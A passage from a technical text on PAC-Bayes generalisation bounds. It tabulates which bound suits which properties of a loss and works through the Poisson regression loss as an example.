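### From the properties of a loss to a bound

The choice depends first on whether the loss has a known upper limit, then on whether it has a lower limit, and finally on its moments. The table gives the penalties at the best λ, with every scale constant (B, σ², v, c, κ and the moment limits) set to 1. The first row also uses a training loss of 0.2.

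| What the user knows for every predictor | Bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The loss lies between 0 and B | Exact form after dividing by B | 0.074 |
| It is non-negative with a limited second moment | One-sided bound, with r or r_ψ | 0.171 |
| It is non-negative with a limited moment of order 1.5 | One-sided bound for weaker moments | 0.35 |
| It has no lower limit but is sub-Gaussian | Sub-Gaussian bound | 0.171 |
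| It has no lower limit but is sub-gamma | Sub-gamma bound, λ below n/c | 0.186 |
| It has no lower limit but a limited second moment | Robust average r_ψ | 0.171 |
| It has no lower limit and only a limited variance | Chi-square bound | 46.9 or more |
| None of these | Clip or mix, and certify the changed loss | none for the original loss |

As before, the user should first subtract any known lower limit, and use the posterior average of any constants that differ greatly between predictors. For moments of order below 2, recent work helps only with one-sided bounds. Eshima and colleagues extend Aminian's one-sided result from finite to infinite sets of predictors, but their bound for infinite sets is not PAC-Bayesian and grows with the complexity of the whole set.

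In *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model*, Lerasle and Roche (2026) study the prediction of counts y from inputs x with the loss exp(β·x) − yβ·x. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient and second derivatives of this loss have no exponential moments. As part of their analysis, Lerasle and Roche prove new PAC-Bayes inequalities for sub-gamma vectors and matrices. Up to constant factors, the maximum likelihood estimate exists once the number of examples exceeds the number of coefficients d, but reaching the usual accuracy takes about exp(‖β*‖²)d examples, where β* is the true coefficient vector. When ‖β*‖ = 2, that is about 55d examples.

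This loss has no lower limit, because it equals y − y ln y when β·x = ln y, and that value falls without limit as y grows. Adding back the omitted term ln(y!), which does not depend on β, turns the loss into −ln p(y|x). This is never negative, because y is a count and so p(y|x) is at most 1. The one-sided bound then applies, and it needs only a second moment. That moment grows roughly like exp(2‖β‖²), so no single M bounds it for all β, and the user has to average it under the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, the average is finite only if the standard deviation in every direction is below 0.5.
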